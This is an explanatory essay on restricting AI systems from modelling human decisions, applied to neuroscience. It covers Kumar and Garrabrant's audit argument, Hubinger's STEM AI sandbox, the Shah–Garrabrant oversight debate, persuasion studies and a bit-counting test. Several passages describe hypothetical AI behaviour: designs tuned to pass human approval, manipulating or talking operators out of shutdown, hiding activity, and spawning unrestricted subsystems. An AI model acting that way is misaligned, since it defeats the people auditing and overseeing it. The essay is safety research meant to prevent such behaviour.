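# How close molecular, systems and cognitive neuroscience come to modelling human decisions

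## The three tiers of neuroscience and the case for an AI without human models

Neuroscience is the scientific study of the nervous system. Its subject matter runs from the proteins in a single cell's membrane to a person deciding what to buy, without a natural break. Some AI safety researchers have suggested building AI systems that do science but know as little as possible about human psychology. This is easy to picture for pure mathematics but harder for neuroscience, because the field has no natural dividing line and somebody has to decide which parts of it such a system may learn.

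A human model is knowledge that lets an AI system predict, imitate or influence what people think, want or do. A restricted AI is trained only on chosen scientific fields, so that it lacks human models. Fields differ in their entanglement, which is how much they reveal about human psychology. The line is the point within neuroscience where knowledge of the nervous system starts to work as a model of human decisions.

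### From ion channels to brain scans

Neurons are the cells that carry signals through the nervous system, and the human brain has billions of them. Each neuron's membrane contains ion channels, protein pores that let charged atoms cross and so produce electrical signals. When enough channels open together, they trigger a spike, a pulse of about a millisecond that travels along the cell to its synapses, the junctions where it passes signals to other neurons. Neuromodulators, such as dopamine and serotonin, are chemicals that alter the responses of many neurons at once. A circuit is a set of connected neurons that perform a function together. Brain imaging is a way to observe a living brain from outside the skull. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity, while electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages at the scalp.

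The UC Davis Center for Neuroscience, in *Research Levels*, divides the field by what each branch tries to explain. Cellular and molecular neuroscience asks how the individual elements work, systems neuroscience how they cooperate to perform particular functions, and cognitive neuroscience how the brain supports cognition. These are the three tiers. (The same list has computational and developmental neuroscience, which cut across all of them.)

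| Tier | Typical question | Typical method | Typical data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular and cellular | How does a sodium channel open, and what blocks it? | Patch clamp: a glass pipette seals onto a scrap of membrane and measures the current through it | Current traces, protein structures, gene sequences |
| Systems | How do connected neurons turn a sight into a movement? | Electrodes in the brain of an animal that performs a task | Spike times, matched to the animal's movements, choices and rewards |
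| Human cognitive | What happens in the brain when a person remembers or chooses? | fMRI or EEG while volunteers do a task | Activity maps, matched to the volunteers' answers and choices |

Choices first appear in the data in the middle row, but they are animals' choices. *Decoding decision-making behavior from sparse neural spiking activity* describes a widely used experiment in which a mouse turns a wheel to bring an image to the centre of a screen. A correct turn earns water, a wrong one triggers a burst of noise, and researchers try to predict the mouse's next choice from the activity of its neurons. The scale of such work has grown quickly. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (2025) reports recordings from 621,733 neurons across 279 brain areas in 139 mice performing a decision task. In *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*,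 Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) recorded through 3,072 channels at once in mice that had learned complicated sequences of licks, and decoded the details of the movement from more than 20 brain regions.

The three tiers divide a continuum, and other people divide it differently. *Levels of the nervous system* (Nielsen, 2010) lists eight levels, from genes through molecules and ions, synapses, small and larger circuits, and the distributed systems visible in imaging, up to behaviour. According to *Methods in Integrative Neuroscience*, a page from CIN, a research centre in Tübingen, the levels interact to produce new properties at the next level up, and explaining what the brain does requires detailed knowledge of that interaction. Neuroscientists therefore have good reason to cross the boundaries that a designer of restricted AI would like to enforce.

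### Why keep an AI away from psychology?

The best-known form of the argument is *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar of the AI company DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI alignment. They wrote about artificial general intelligence, AI that could handle most intellectual work. Much safety research then aimed to have such systems learn human values from what people say, do and approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant pointed out that approval is only a proxy for what people want on reflection, because people judge outcomes with limited time and information. A human model captures how people make those judgements, so a system that optimises hard against it may drift away from what they want. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, by which a measure loses its value once it becomes a target.

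Kumar and Garrabrant's main example is an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Engineers run it on made-up city data, then on stranger made-up data, and each time it returns a reasonable-looking design with metrics and supporting arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that whether the engineers should build the design depends on what the AI knows about them. If it knows only about transit, a design that looks good is probably good, but if it also has a detailed model of what people approve of, the design may look good because of that model.

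Suppose, for illustration, that one candidate design in ten is good, and that the engineers approve nine in ten of the good designs and one in ten of the bad ones. An approved design then has an even chance of being good (0.09 against 0.09). If knowledge of the engineers lets half the bad designs through, the chance falls to one in six (0.09 against 0.45). The engineers are as careful as before, but their check is no longer independent of the designs. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares from past exam papers. As the student's score rises, it becomes a less reliable measure of their grasp of the subject.

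Leaving out human models does not restore full independence, because when engineers reject a flawed design, debug the system and try again, they also select for designs whose flaws they miss. Kumar and Garrabrant regard this pressure as weaker, because it acts only between versions of the system, whereas a human model shapes every output.

Manipulation is the more alarming worry. A system that hides its activity, or talks an operator out of switching it off, needs some idea of what mistakes people make and how they react. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that a system that models people is very close in design to one that manipulates them, so a small error in building the first could produce the second. They also give a toy example of an error in the goal, a flipped plus or minus sign, which does far less harm in a system that optimises puzzle-solving than in one whose objective refers to human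 preferences.

They also raise the possibility of unexpected agents. People pursue goals, and a system that searches for a good way to predict them may end up running something like an agent inside itself, with goals of its own. They think human modelling raises this risk only slightly, and their case depends much more on the loss of independent audits.

Kumar and Garrabrant make two concessions that matter for neuroscience. They accept that even tasks that seem independent of people leak at least a little information about human motives. A transit system has to suit its passengers, so the statement of the task contains facts about people, and abstract puzzles carry traces of whoever wrote them. Kumar and Garrabrant also accept that a system without human models may be hard to put to good use. Yet they conclude that designers should decide early whether to model people at all, and then either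 do it very well or avoid it. That all-or-nothing choice is awkward in neuroscience, where research is entangled with human modelling to varying degrees. A drug for chronic pain, for instance, has to work on an ion channel and also make a patient feel better.

### How well AI systems persuade people now

In 2019 the worry about manipulation rested on reasoning alone. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, have since measured persuasion, a related skill, in four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. They compared how far leading AI models and human persuaders moved people's agreement with British policy positions, on a scale of 0 to 100. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models moved people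 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In a separate contest, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with professional fundraisers added 6.6 pence to the average gift, and a conversation with an AI added 21.3 pence.

The reason for the AI's advantage supports the case against human models less well than the result itself does. The AI models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters needed about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, notes a similar pattern in an earlier British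 study of more than 42,000 people, where including many facts helped and tailoring the message to the individual did little. A restricted AI would still have plenty of facts, at least within its own science, so withholding psychology may remove less persuasive power than Kumar and Garrabrant's argument suggests. This remains unsettled because the experiments used general-purpose models trained on huge amounts of human writing.

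The evidence on audits is more worrying. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants' sense that a persuader had made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. These participants were paid survey-takers. Transit engineers, or other experts checking a design in their own field, should do better, but nobody measured how much better.

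The effects also fade. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's average effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. Simon argues that the hard part outside the laboratory is getting anyone's attention, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds little sign of success in real campaigns. One American campaign that used AI chatbots for text messages got a reply from 1.7% of the voters it targeted. These findings are reassuring about elections, but less so about scientific AI, because its auditors have to read what the system writes.

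### STEM AI and its sandbox

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, turned the general idea into a training plan called STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which are methods for reading what a model computes internally, to check that it never considers anything outside those subjects. Hubinger hoped the system could solve very hard technical problems but would be far less able to deceive its operators. He thought the benefits from work such as protein folding or nanotechnology might exceed those of any other form of advanced AI, and he listed cures for major illnesses among them. Many major illnesses are brain disorders, so the plan would involve neuroscience almost immediately.

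Hubinger did not think the sandbox would be enough. He expected the most capable STEM systems to come into conflict with people by default, since more resources help with nearly any goal. Restricting a model to scientific problems is supposed to prevent it from reasoning this way, but it can still create other models that may not be restricted. For example, a program that searches for better algorithms could find one that makes plans involving the wider world, even if the program itself never modelled that world.

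Hubinger saw two possible remedies. Developers could try to prevent the model from searching internally for ways to reach a goal, or they could permit only short-sighted search, which picks an output by a fixed standard and ignores the output's later effects. He hoped that leaving out human models would make either restriction easier to enforce, because modelling an agent tends to make a system more like one.

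The plan has another drawback, which Hubinger treats as serious. A system that must not model people cannot help align later AI systems with them. STEM AI could therefore produce powerful technology that speeds up the building of advanced AI without making that AI safer. Hubinger mentions whole-brain emulation (running a brain in software) as an application that might help, though he is unsure. Emulation would also require a great deal of neuroscience.

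### The price in human oversight

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, raised a different objection in a recorded conversation with Garrabrant in February 2021. Several leading safety methods have people judge the reasoning behind a system's answers as well as the answers themselves. A system that learns from those judgements also learns about the people who make them, so developers who avoid human models have to give up much of this oversight. They can still reward correct results, but the process that produces them could be arbitrarily strange. Shah thought good oversight could reduce the risk substantially, and he doubted that building a system with very little knowledge of people was a plausible route to success.

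He granted that the amount of leakage depends on the task. He guessed that feedback on reasoning might give a physics system ten times as much information about humans as it would otherwise have, though he said he had made the number up. He thought a marketing system would gain perhaps 1%, because its job already requires knowledge of people. If so, the overseers could be among the largest sources of information about humans that a restricted AI receives.

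Garrabrant answered that the two approaches carry different kinds of risk. A system that works out for itself how to reason may do so in ways nobody understands. With a system that models people, it is hard to tell good behaviour from bad. He thought that with some twenty years of effort, researchers might learn to distinguish a superintelligent system thinking about physics from one thinking about people. He saw no hope of distinguishing one that uses its knowledge of people honestly from one that uses it to manipulate them. Overseers would therefore find a ban on all thought about people much easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation. Garrabrant did not claim to know which risk was greater. He wanted work on both approaches, and hardly anyone was working on AI without human models.

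Shah agreed that the STEM approach looked less risky for systems somewhat more capable than people. But he found it more frightening than the alternative for vastly more capable systems, because a system with its own goals would have reason to learn about the people around it and could do so quickly. Garrabrant did not want anyone to rely on the approach forever either.

His reply depends on a visible difference between thinking about science and thinking about people. That difference exists in physics, but in neuroscience, an overseer who finds a system reasoning about dopamine and reward cannot tell from the topic whether its conclusions are about a mouse or about the overseer.

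## Deciding what counts as a model of human decisions

Topic alone cannot settle whether a piece of knowledge counts as a model of human decisions, so a developer has to ask what it would let a system do. For decisions, the definition of a human model covers the abilities to predict a person's choice, change it, and copy the procedure that produces it. Some knowledge gives a system only one of these abilities.

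### Predicting, changing and copying a choice

Propofol, a common general anaesthetic, strengthens the effect of GABA, the brain's main inhibitory chemical, and so reduces neural activity until the patient loses consciousness. An anaesthetist who understands this can stop a person from choosing anything, but cannot tell from it whether that person prefers tea or coffee. By contrast, a newsagent who has sold a man the same paper every morning for ten years can predict tomorrow's purchase almost perfectly, but may have no idea how to sell him a different paper.

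Copying a decision procedure also differs from predicting its outcome. Suppose two diners each return to whichever of two restaurants has served him or her better so far. A program that runs this rule copies their procedure exactly, but it cannot predict where either will eat tonight without a record of their past meals.

The worries in *Thoughts on Human Models* depend on different abilities. To produce designs that merely look good, an AI has to predict approval, and the essay's example of a human model is a program that accurately predicts whether people will approve of a described outcome. To manipulate people, an AI has to be able to influence them. A program that copies enough of a person, unlike the newsagent's sales ledger, might itself be able to suffer, and its operators might mistreat it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this problem mind crime.

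Influence here should mean steering, the power to bring about one particular choice among several that the person could still make, because manipulation depends on it. If any influence on what people do counted, the pharmacology of propofol would be a human model, and so would knowing how to lock a door. Hackenburg and colleagues measured steering in their persuasion experiments, and the small benefit of tailored messages in the earlier British study suggests that steering may not require much ability to predict a particular person.

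### How many bits a body of knowledge supplies

Prediction is the easiest of the three abilities to measure. Information theory expresses uncertainty in bits. The uncertainty H of a choice is the sum of p log₂(1/p) over all the options, where p is each option's probability. A choice between two equally likely options has 1 bit of uncertainty. The mutual information between two things is how much learning one reduces uncertainty about the other, on average. *Thoughts on Human Models* argues that bugs would do less harm if the mutual information between an AI's knowledge and human preferences were low.

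For drawing the line, the relevant figure is what the knowledge adds once the predictor knows the situation:

information supplied = H(choice, given the situation) − H(choice, given the situation and the knowledge)

If two options are equally likely given the situation, the choice between them carries 1 bit of uncertainty. A predictor that gives 75% to one option each time and is right 75% of the time reduces this to 0.75 × log₂(1/0.75) + 0.25 × log₂(1/0.25), or 0.311 + 0.5 = 0.811 bits. It has therefore supplied 0.189 bits of information. The same calculation for other success rates shows that the bits accumulate slowly at first.

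| Even choices predicted correctly | Uncertainty left (bits) | Information supplied (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.000 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.971 | 0.029 |
| 75% | 0.811 | 0.189 |
| 90% | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 99% | 0.081 | 0.919 |

These figures hold for a predictor that is equally confident every time and calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches its success rate. Accuracy alone is a poor guide because the loss also depends on how confident each prediction is. A predictor that assigns 99% probability to every prediction and is right 75% of the time has an average loss of 1.67 bits, which is worse than assigning 50% to each option. A predictor that is certain and correct on half the choices, and assigns 50% to each option on the rest, is also right 75% of the time but supplies 0.5 bits of information per choice.

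Accuracy is also a poor guide when the situation nearly determines the choice. If 99 in 100 people offered a free £5 or £10 note take the £10, always predicting £10 is right 99% of the time, but only 0.08 bits of uncertainty remain for neuroscience to resolve. However, this baseline already includes knowledge about people, because it assumes they usually take the larger note. A developer who measures an AI against such a well-informed baseline will underestimate how much the AI knows.

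Another difficulty is that mutual information relates things that vary together, such as brain scans and choices. A textbook stays the same from one choice to the next, so its mutual information with those choices is zero, even if reading it improves people's predictions. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) offers a way round this. It measures information by how much a clue lowers the best average loss that a limited set of predictors can achieve. In the paper's example, intercepted, encrypted messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans because unlimited computation could decrypt them, but they tell a reader without that computation almost nothing until somebody breaks the code.

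*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version of usable information, which measures how much a clue helps a predictor that already has some other variable. The developer wants this quantity, with a brain scan as the clue and the situation as the other variable. A textbook has to be measured slightly differently because it changes the predictor, not the clue. The developer can compare the best predictor available before training on the textbook with the best one available afterwards, on the same choices in the same situations. The fall in average loss is the number of bits the textbook supplies.

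Any such score depends on the predictor as well as the knowledge. Xu and colleagues prove that a larger set of predictors never does worse on average loss, and they note that computation can create usable information, as decryption does. A textbook that doesn't improve a current model's predictions may improve those of a stronger model, or of the same model given more time to process the material. Small effects also require many recorded choices to detect. The error bound that Xu and colleagues derive typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as many choices.

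### Influence and combinations

Suppose a compound, given secretly, raises the chance that a person accepts a risky bet from 50% to 75%. Knowing about the compound doesn't help predict the choices of people who haven't taken it, so a test on ordinary choices would give that knowledge a score of zero. If the test included dosed people and the predictor knew who they were, the score would be 0.189 bits for each of them. The test can therefore detect knowledge of an intervention only if the developer has already thought of that intervention, which is a serious weakness when the system being tested might invent its own.

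Combinations of inputs are harder still. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, use the exclusive-or function, whose output is 1 when two inputs differ and 0 when they match. If the inputs are two fair coin tosses, neither alone gives any information about the output, but together they determine it. Williams and Beer call this synergy. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) gives a neural version, in which an exclusive-or network combines two cells' responses and activates a downstream neuron only if there is one small bar on the screen.

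The two diners are a looser example of the same thing. Their rule alone gives a predictor no information about tonight's restaurant, and a diary of their past meals helps little without information on how they use the past. With both, the predictor can work out most of the answer. A developer who tests the rule and the diary separately would approve both.

Most real sources overlap as well as combine. One of Williams and Beer's examples has three equally likely outcomes, which could be a diner's choice of soup, fish or pie. One source reveals whether the choice is soup, and another reveals whether it is fish. Together they identify the choice and supply 1.585 bits, while either source alone supplies 0.918. Williams and Beer divide the total into 0.585 bits that both sources supply, 0.333 that only the soup source supplies, 0.333 that only the fish source supplies, and 0.333 that are available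 only when the sources are combined. Deleting the soup source therefore removes 0.667 bits and leaves 0.918, more than half the total. A developer who deletes one branch of neuroscience should likewise expect to lose only what no other branch supplies. The exact split depends on how the parts are defined. *Bits from Biology* explains that subtracting ordinary mutual-information terms cannot separate them, so researchers have to choose axioms first.

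### Marr's three levels

A score measures how much a body of knowledge helps a predictor, but not which kind of knowledge is responsible. Neuroscientists have a well-known scheme for distinguishing the kinds. Marr (1982) argued that understanding an information-processing system requires understanding it at three levels: the problem it solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical machinery that carries out the procedure.

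Marr's example is a supermarket cash register. The problem it solves is addition, and Marr derives this from what shoppers should pay. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, paying for two piles separately should cost the same as paying for them together, and returning an item should cancel its price. Only addition meets all these conditions. The procedure is to add the rightmost digits first and carry. The machinery may be transistors or a child with a pencil, and both may use the same procedure. Two programmers used wooden construction toys to build a machine that played noughts and crosses by the standard unbeatable method.

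The levels do not correspond one-to-one with the three tiers. The experiment in which a mouse turns a wheel for water belongs to the systems tier, but it can show what the mouse is trying to achieve, how it weighs what it sees, and which cells carry out the decision.

If we know that a woman choosing lunch from a menu wants a filling meal for under £10 and cannot eat nuts, we can predict a good deal about her choice without knowing anything about brains. This is a model of her decision at the level of the problem. At the level of the procedure, she might read from the top and stop at the first acceptable dish. Knowing this lets us predict her mistakes too, since she will miss any better dish lower down, and a restaurant could exploit the habit by listing its most profitable dishes first. Marr observed that different procedures fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits, and he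 used such failures to rule out one of his own theories of depth vision.

A procedure can be enough to predict an animal's behaviour in some detail. Marr describes work by Werner Reichardt and Tomaso Poggio on how a housefly steers towards a target. Their equation has no terms for neurons, only for the target's angle in the fly's view and how fast that angle is changing. It accounts for why the fly intercepts another fly a few inches away but fails to intercept an elephant at a hundred yards.

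Marr put spikes and synapses at the level of machinery, and he compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. If the same is true of decisions, the molecular tier should contain very little that models them. Marr did allow exceptions. For example, people can match any colour with a suitable mixture of three primaries, mainly because the eye has three types of cone cell, so a fact about cells predicts what people will report seeing. But predicting perception is very different from predicting what somebody will buy.

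A model of human decisions can therefore start at either of the upper levels. It can start with the problem, if the goals are those of actual people, or with the procedure, if people use it. Whether research on the neural machinery can be kept separate from such models depends on how loosely the levels connect. In an earlier paper, *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, Marr and Poggio listed four levels and called them nearly independent. In *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, Poggio (2012) argued that it was time to stress the connections again, and that a good theory of the brain should make predictions at every level from biophysics to computation. The better neuroscientists become at building such theories, the more often a paper about cells will also describe a procedure.

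Poggio also wanted to add learning as a separate level, above the problem. He pointed out that somebody who knows how a system learns to recognise objects can build a machine that does the same without finding out what procedure it has learned. Two colleagues whose comments he printed were unconvinced. Keith Nishihara thought that learning has its own problem, procedure and machinery, and Joel Leibo could not see how anyone could describe a system completely at the level of learning. In the same paper Poggio dismissed deep learning networks as probably a distraction, but such networks now imitate human writing although nobody can spell out the procedure they follow. Whether or not learning is a separate level, copying human behaviour may therefore require only a learning rule and enough records of that behaviour.

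### Three places to draw the line

The strictest option is to exclude all knowledge of the brain. The best reason for it is that it is easy to enforce, since an overseer who finds any reasoning about neurons knows immediately that something has gone wrong. But it would rule out research on epilepsy, dementia, chronic pain and every other disorder of the nervous system. The boundary is also blurred, because sodium channels carry electrical signals in the heart too, so a system that learns cardiology learns part of the molecular tier. Much of the excluded material would also be harmless by all three measures, because knowing how a sodium channel opens does not let anyone predict, steer or copy a person's choices.

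A developer could instead allow the machinery and exclude the procedures of learning and choice, whatever species they come from. The main argument for this is synergy. If people learn from reward as mice do, a procedure worked out in mice needs only some facts about a person to become a model of that person. But the exclusion would remove much of systems neuroscience, including the findings about decisions from recordings of 139 mice. It would hamper research on addiction, where learning and choice are part of the illness. It would also affect computer science, because engineers train machines with related rules, such as those that use reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the one expected.

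The most permissive option excludes only data on human behaviour, meaning records of what people chose, said or reported feeling. This targets the material that makes a model specific to people, since the diners' rule can't predict their choices without their history. Developers can also usually tell whether a dataset had human subjects. But the system keeps the procedures, so a small leak of human data could complete the model, and both the wording of a task and the overseers' feedback are human data. The exclusion would also hinder medical research, since a painkiller trial depends largely on patients' reports of how much they hurt.

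None of these options is right for every purpose, so the test from here on looks at abilities. It puts three questions to any body of neuroscience:

1. How many bits does it supply about a person's choice, beyond the situation, to the strongest predictor available?
2. Does it help somebody steer a person towards a particular option?
3. Does it supply a procedure that would choose as people do if a machine ran it?

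The developer should ask each question about the knowledge alone, then about the knowledge combined with everything else the system has learned. Knowledge counts as a model of human decisions if it helps with steering or copying, or if it supplies more bits than the developer allows. Theory does not set that allowance, and the value of a given amount depends on how it is used. An extra 0.03 bits is nearly worthless against one person but may be valuable to somebody who makes a million offers.

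For now, the line is at the procedures of learning and choice. An overly strict line is easier to correct than a lax one, because a developer can add excluded data later but will already have trained the system on any data wrongly included.

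## Where behaviour enters the study of ion channels and synapses

Excluding work that relies on procedures of learning and choice removes very little of the physics in molecular and cellular neuroscience, because most of the data at this level come from single cells or single proteins. But the notes biologists attach to the physics often describe a protein by what an animal does, or how a person feels, when the protein is missing or blocked.

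### How a nerve impulse arises

The inside of a resting neuron sits at about −70 millivolts (mV) relative to the fluid outside, and it contains far less sodium. Both differences pull positively charged sodium ions inwards, but at rest almost all the sodium channels are shut. If signals from other neurons raise the voltage to about −55 mV, enough channels open for sodium to flood in. The incoming charge raises the voltage further, which opens more channels, and in well under a millisecond the inside of the cell becomes positive. The sodium channels then shut and potassium channels open. Potassium carries positive charge out, so the voltage falls back. By then the voltage change has triggered the same process in the next stretch of membrane, which is how the spike travels.

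Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*, turned this into mathematics. They worked on the giant nerve fibre of a squid, held its voltage at chosen values and measured the current that flowed. By replacing the sodium in the surrounding sea water with choline, they could tell which part of the current sodium carried. In modern notation, their equation for that part is:

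I = g m³h (V − E)

- I is the sodium current through a square centimetre of membrane.
- g is the conductance, or ease of flow, that this patch would have with every sodium channel open.
- m runs from 0 to 1 and describes activation, the opening of the channels. It rises quickly when the voltage rises.
- h also runs from 0 to 1 and describes how far the channels are from inactivation, the shutting that follows. It falls more slowly when the voltage rises.
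- V is the voltage across the membrane, and E is the sodium equilibrium potential, the voltage at which sodium has no net tendency to move either way.

*Truncating tau reveals different pathophysiological actions of oligomers in single neurons* explains the cube simply. Each sodium channel has three identical fast gates and one slower gate. If each fast gate is open with probability m and the slow one with probability h, the probability that all four are open is m × m × m × h.

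E depends on the sodium concentrations on the two sides of the membrane. The formula is E = (RT/F) ln(outside/inside), where R is the gas constant, T the absolute temperature and F the charge on a mole of ions. At 37°C, RT/F is 26.7 mV. Typical concentrations are 145 millimoles per litre outside and 12 inside, a ratio of 12.1, whose natural logarithm is 2.49. Multiplying the two gives about +67 mV. A resting neuron at −70 mV is therefore 137 mV away from sodium's equilibrium, which explains why the ions rush in as soon as they can. (The current comes out negative, the modern sign for positive charge entering a cell.)

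With Hodgkin and Huxley's rates for m and h, the two terms produce a pulse of sodium conductance. At rest, m is about 0.05 and h about 0.6, so m³h is roughly 0.00009 and hardly any sodium gets through. If an experimenter raises the voltage by 50 mV and holds it there, m³h climbs to about 0.17 in under a millisecond. After five milliseconds it is back to about 0.01, although the voltage has not changed, because h has fallen sharply. At small voltage changes, an extra 4 mV multiplies the sodium conductance by about 2.7. From this steep rise, Hodgkin and Huxley inferred that some part of the membrane carrying about six charges must move when the voltage changes.

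Hodgkin and Huxley saw little hope of deriving the conductances in their equations from first principles, and they warned that the physical picture they offered was unlikely to be correct. They used a fourth power for potassium and admitted that a fifth or sixth might have fitted better, but thought it was not worth the extra complication. *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* notes that their papers never mention ion channels.

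The equations are not a model of human decisions by any of the test's three parts. They give no information about what anyone chooses and no procedure for choosing, and a dentist's local anaesthetic, which blocks sodium channels, steers a patient no more than propofol does. Billions of such equations joined by a correct wiring diagram might model decisions, but the equations do not supply the diagram. Withholding them would also hinder research such as *Truncating tau*, which uses the same sodium equation to study how clumps of tau, a protein involved in Alzheimer's disease, affect single neurons.

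### Synapses that change with use

When a spike reaches the end of a neuron, it opens calcium channels there. Calcium flows in and causes small packets of a chemical, the neurotransmitter, to empty into the narrow gap between that neuron and the next. The neurotransmitter binds to receptors on the receiving neuron, and many of these receptors are themselves ion channels. Glutamate, the most common excitatory neurotransmitter, raises the receiving neuron's voltage and makes that neuron more likely to fire.

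At resting voltage, a magnesium ion blocks the pore of the NMDA receptor, a type of glutamate receptor. *Presynaptic Ionotropic Receptors Controlling and Modulating the Rules for Spike Timing-Dependent Plasticity* explains that the receptor passes current only when glutamate has bound to it, a sign that the sending cell has fired, and the receiving cell's voltage has risen enough to dislodge the magnesium. It therefore detects when both cells are active at once. Calcium then enters and can start the chemical changes that strengthen the synapse. Sherwood, Oliet and Panatier (2021), in *NMDARs, Coincidence Detectors of Astrocytic and Neuronal Activities*, add that a second chemical must bind alongside glutamate. Astrocytes, which are not neurons, control its supply.

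The order of firing matters as well. If the sending cell fires just before the receiving cell, the synapse usually strengthens, and if it fires just after, the synapse weakens. Neuroscientists call this spike-timing-dependent plasticity. Let Δt be the time of the receiving cell's spike minus the time of the sending cell's spike. The standard rule for the change in strength, Δw, is:

Δw = A₊ e^(−Δt/τ₊) when Δt is positive

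Δw = −A₋ e^(Δt/τ₋) when Δt is negative

A₊ and A₋ set the largest possible changes, and τ₊ and τ₋ set how quickly the effect fades as the gap between the spikes grows. For example, if A₊ is 1% and τ₊ is 20 milliseconds, a gap of 10 milliseconds strengthens the synapse by 0.61% and a gap of 40 milliseconds by 0.14%.

According to *Timing to be precise?*, experimenters have found timing-dependent plasticity in every species they have tested for it, from insects to humans. The details vary more than the formula suggests. *Modulation of Spike-Timing Dependent Plasticity* groups the known forms under three systems for detecting coincidence, only one of which relies on the NMDA receptor for both strengthening and weakening. Smith (2025), in *A new mode of action for unconventional NMDA receptors*, discusses a form of weakening in mice that, contrary to the classic account, depends on NMDA receptors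 on the sending side of the synapse.

### Does a local learning rule model a learner?

The wording of the line seems to exclude the timing rule, because the rule is a learning procedure and operates at human synapses. The idea behind it even came from a psychologist, Donald Hebb, who proposed that cells that fire together strengthen their connections.

A hypothetical circuit of two neurons illustrates the worry. One neuron fires at the sight of food and triggers salivation. The other responds to a bell and has a weak synapse onto the first. If the bell neuron regularly fires 10 milliseconds before the food neuron, the timing rule strengthens the synapse until the bell alone triggers salivation. This circuit, with a single equation for learning, seems to reproduce the conditioning Pavlov observed in dogs.

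But the rule explains only part of the behaviour. Whoever drew the circuit decided which cell responded to the bell and which one controlled salivation. The 10-millisecond interval is also unrealistically short, because a real bell may ring a second or more before the food arrives, and the rule has no effect over an interval that long. An animal needs some way to link events that far apart and to tell useful coincidences from useless ones.

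*Modulation of Spike-Timing Dependent Plasticity* argues for adding a third factor to the rule, alongside the activity of the two cells. In many such models, this factor is a neuromodulator such as dopamine, which arrives after the spikes and determines whether the synapse changes. If its release depends on reward, the rule becomes a procedure for learning from reward, which people also do.

The line can therefore run between the two-cell rule and the reward-gated rule. The two-cell rule describes how a synapse responds to spikes and includes no measure of whether the outcome was good for the animal. It also adds almost nothing to a system's ability to copy people, because any system that knows modern computer science already has more powerful learning rules. The reward-gated rule belongs on the other side. Deleting the word "reward" from a paper would not make the paper safe, since a system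 could run the rule without knowing what the third factor stands for.

The boundary is less clear for measurements in brain slices. Experimenters sometimes wash dopamine over a slice and find that it changes the timing window. No animal is making a choice, but a record of when the dopamine must arrive is close to a statement of the reward-gated rule. A cautious developer would exclude those timing measurements and keep data on which receptors the dopamine binds to.

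### What AI does with molecular data

Most AI work at this tier needs nothing like a model of a human. AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins and how they fit together with other molecules. Boltz-2, released in 2025, also estimates how tightly a small molecule binds to its target. Such programs can suggest where a drug might bind to a sodium channel and which change to the drug would make it bind more tightly. They work from protein sequences, measured structures and binding strengths.

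Electrophysiologists, who study electrical signals in cells, often work backwards from recorded currents to the equations that describe them. *Hodgkin–Huxley revisited* applies approximate Bayesian methods to the 1952 model. It treats the model's six opening and closing rates as unknowns and tests how well data can identify them. Researchers now train neural networks for the same kind of fitting. In this work too, the data are voltages and currents, and the species they come from hardly matters.

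Single-cell gene expression raises the first real difficulty. It measures which genes are active in each of thousands or millions of cells, and models trained on it, such as the Arc Institute's State (2025), predict how a cell's gene activity will change after a drug or a genetic change. The gene counts alone are harmless by all three measures. But human brain tissue comes from donors, and each donor's file may list a psychiatric diagnosis, the medicines the person took or a death by suicide. A model trained on both learns to connect cells with facts about particular people's lives.

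Language models bring in human material less visibly. *International Mouse Phenotyping Consortium Portal* (Wilson, Bülbül Ataç and colleagues, 2025) describes a database that connects mouse genes to human diseases. When two descriptions don't match exactly, the database uses an OpenAI model to turn each one into a list of numbers and compares the lists. The model learned from human writing, so the lists can be similar because people write about the two descriptions in similar ways. A developer who removes every behavioural word but keeps the similarity scores may therefore keep some of what the words meant.

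### Receptors described by mood, genes named after behaviour

The mu-opioid receptor shows how easily a molecular description turns into a psychological one. It binds morphine, activates a signalling protein inside the cell and opens potassium channels, which makes the neuron less likely to fire. Reference works usually go on to mention pain relief, euphoria and addiction. Nobody can observe euphoria in a dish of cells, so that part is based on what people have said about taking opioids.

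Encyclopaedia entries on neuromodulators constantly refer to behaviour. An entry on the serotonin transporter, which carries serotonin back into the cell that released it, will mention that antidepressants block it, and one on the dopamine D2 receptor will mention antipsychotics. Even the names of these drug classes are behavioural labels. A chemist can avoid them by writing "serotonin transporter inhibitor" instead of "antidepressant" without losing any fact about binding. But the new name leaves out the fact that blocking this protein affects how people feel, which somebody would need to know to choose it as a target for influencing them.

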